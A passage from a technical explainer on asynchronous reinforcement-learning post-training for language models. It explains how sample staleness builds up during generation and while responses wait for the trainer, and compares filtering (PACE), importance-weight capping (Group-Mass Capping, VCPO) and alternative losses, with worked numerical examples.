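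*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) reports that, as samples got older, the method worked on maths with a dense model but could deteriorate on Countdown and with a mixture-of-experts model. A more accurate estimate of the average score improved learning, but it couldn't correct for the older policy's influence on the text before each token or on what came after it.

### Where staleness builds up

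*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* measures separately how stale a response becomes while the model is writing it (*generation staleness*) and while it waits for the trainer (*waiting staleness*). If token $t$ of a $T$-token response came from version $v_t$ of the policy, the trainer was at version $c$ when the response finished, and it used the response at version $j$, the average staleness is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j - v_t) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t)}_{\text{generation}} + \underbrace{(j - c)}_{\text{waiting}}.$$

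Suppose version 10 generated the first 400 tokens of a response and version 11 generated the other 600. If the response finished at version 12 and the trainer used it at version 15, its generation staleness is 1.4 and its waiting staleness is 3.

Waiting staleness grows when the generators produce responses faster than the trainer can use them. With 2,048 finished responses in the pool and 512 used per update, a response waits about four updates. The backlog doesn't speed up training, since the trainer already has all the data it can handle.

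The paper's method, PACE, discards some finished responses when the pool exceeds a target size. With a target of 512, it would aim to reject 75% of responses in this example until the backlog cleared. Rejecting the oldest would remove too many long responses, which often come from harder problems. PACE therefore gives generation staleness less weight when the probabilities of a response's text have changed little since the model wrote it, but always counts waiting staleness in full.

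On maths with Qwen3 models, PACE matched synchronous accuracy with 47.1% less GPU time. At the same elapsed time, its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than an asynchronous run without filtering. Those experiments kept the division of GPUs between generation and training fixed. A persistent backlog means the run has more generation capacity than it needs, so moving GPUs to training could reduce the waiting without discarding finished work.

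### Limit staleness, correct for it, or change the loss

Researchers disagree about which of these to rely on. The case for limiting staleness is that large lags add little speed. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, throughput stopped rising beyond a maximum staleness of 2. Larger lags can also slow learning before they cause a collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that raising the maximum slowed early training, most of all at a limit of 8.

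Song and colleagues' boundary strengthens this argument for ordinary GRPO. Going from $S = 8$ to $S = 16$ halves the highest safe learning rate, so each update moves the policy about half as far. A run with the longer interval would need twice as many updates per hour to make the same progress.

Limits on staleness sometimes make generators or trainers wait. This matters most for agents, whose tasks can take from minutes to days. Corrections let a system keep those slow responses, but their designers disagree about what to control. VCPO takes a smaller step when a few responses dominate. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, He, Jin and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about the bias that comes from capping each response's weight.

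*Group-Mass Capping* limits the average weight $\bar\rho$ of all the responses to a prompt to $1+\epsilon$. If the average exceeds this limit, the method multiplies every weight in the group by $(1+\epsilon)/\bar\rho$.

If four responses have weights of 3.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the cap is 1.2, capping each weight individually reduces the first to 1.2 and the average to 0.55. Group-Mass Capping leaves the weights unchanged because their average, 1, is below the cap. If the weights were 6.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, their average would be 2, and the method would multiply all of them by 0.6. This makes the group's update smaller without changing its direction.

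He and colleagues prove that capping a group's average weight is enough to bound the gradient's average squared size. With old samples from a fixed policy, the expected weight is 1, so a large group's average rarely exceeds the cap and the bias disappears as the group grows, whereas capping each response's weight separately can leave a bias however large the group is. In their convergence bound, the delay-related penalty grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ when the cap is tight, compared with $1/\epsilon^4$ for an earlier method that discards responses with large weights.

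Even with this guarantee, one response can dominate. In the first group of four, the effective sample size is only 1.7, so VCPO would lower the learning rate where Group-Mass Capping would not intervene. He and colleagues report that, at large delays, their method performed best among the stable methods they tested on reasoning tasks with Qwen3 models.

Changing the loss can avoid importance weights, but it doesn't remove the need for fresh samples. OAPL stayed stable when its generator received new model weights only every 100 updates, while trajectory balance became unstable on GSM8K when the interval rose from two updates to four with the same KL coefficient. A fair comparison of losses or corrections would vary both the interval and the learning rate for each one, since a method can appear to tolerate older samples only because it takes smaller steps.
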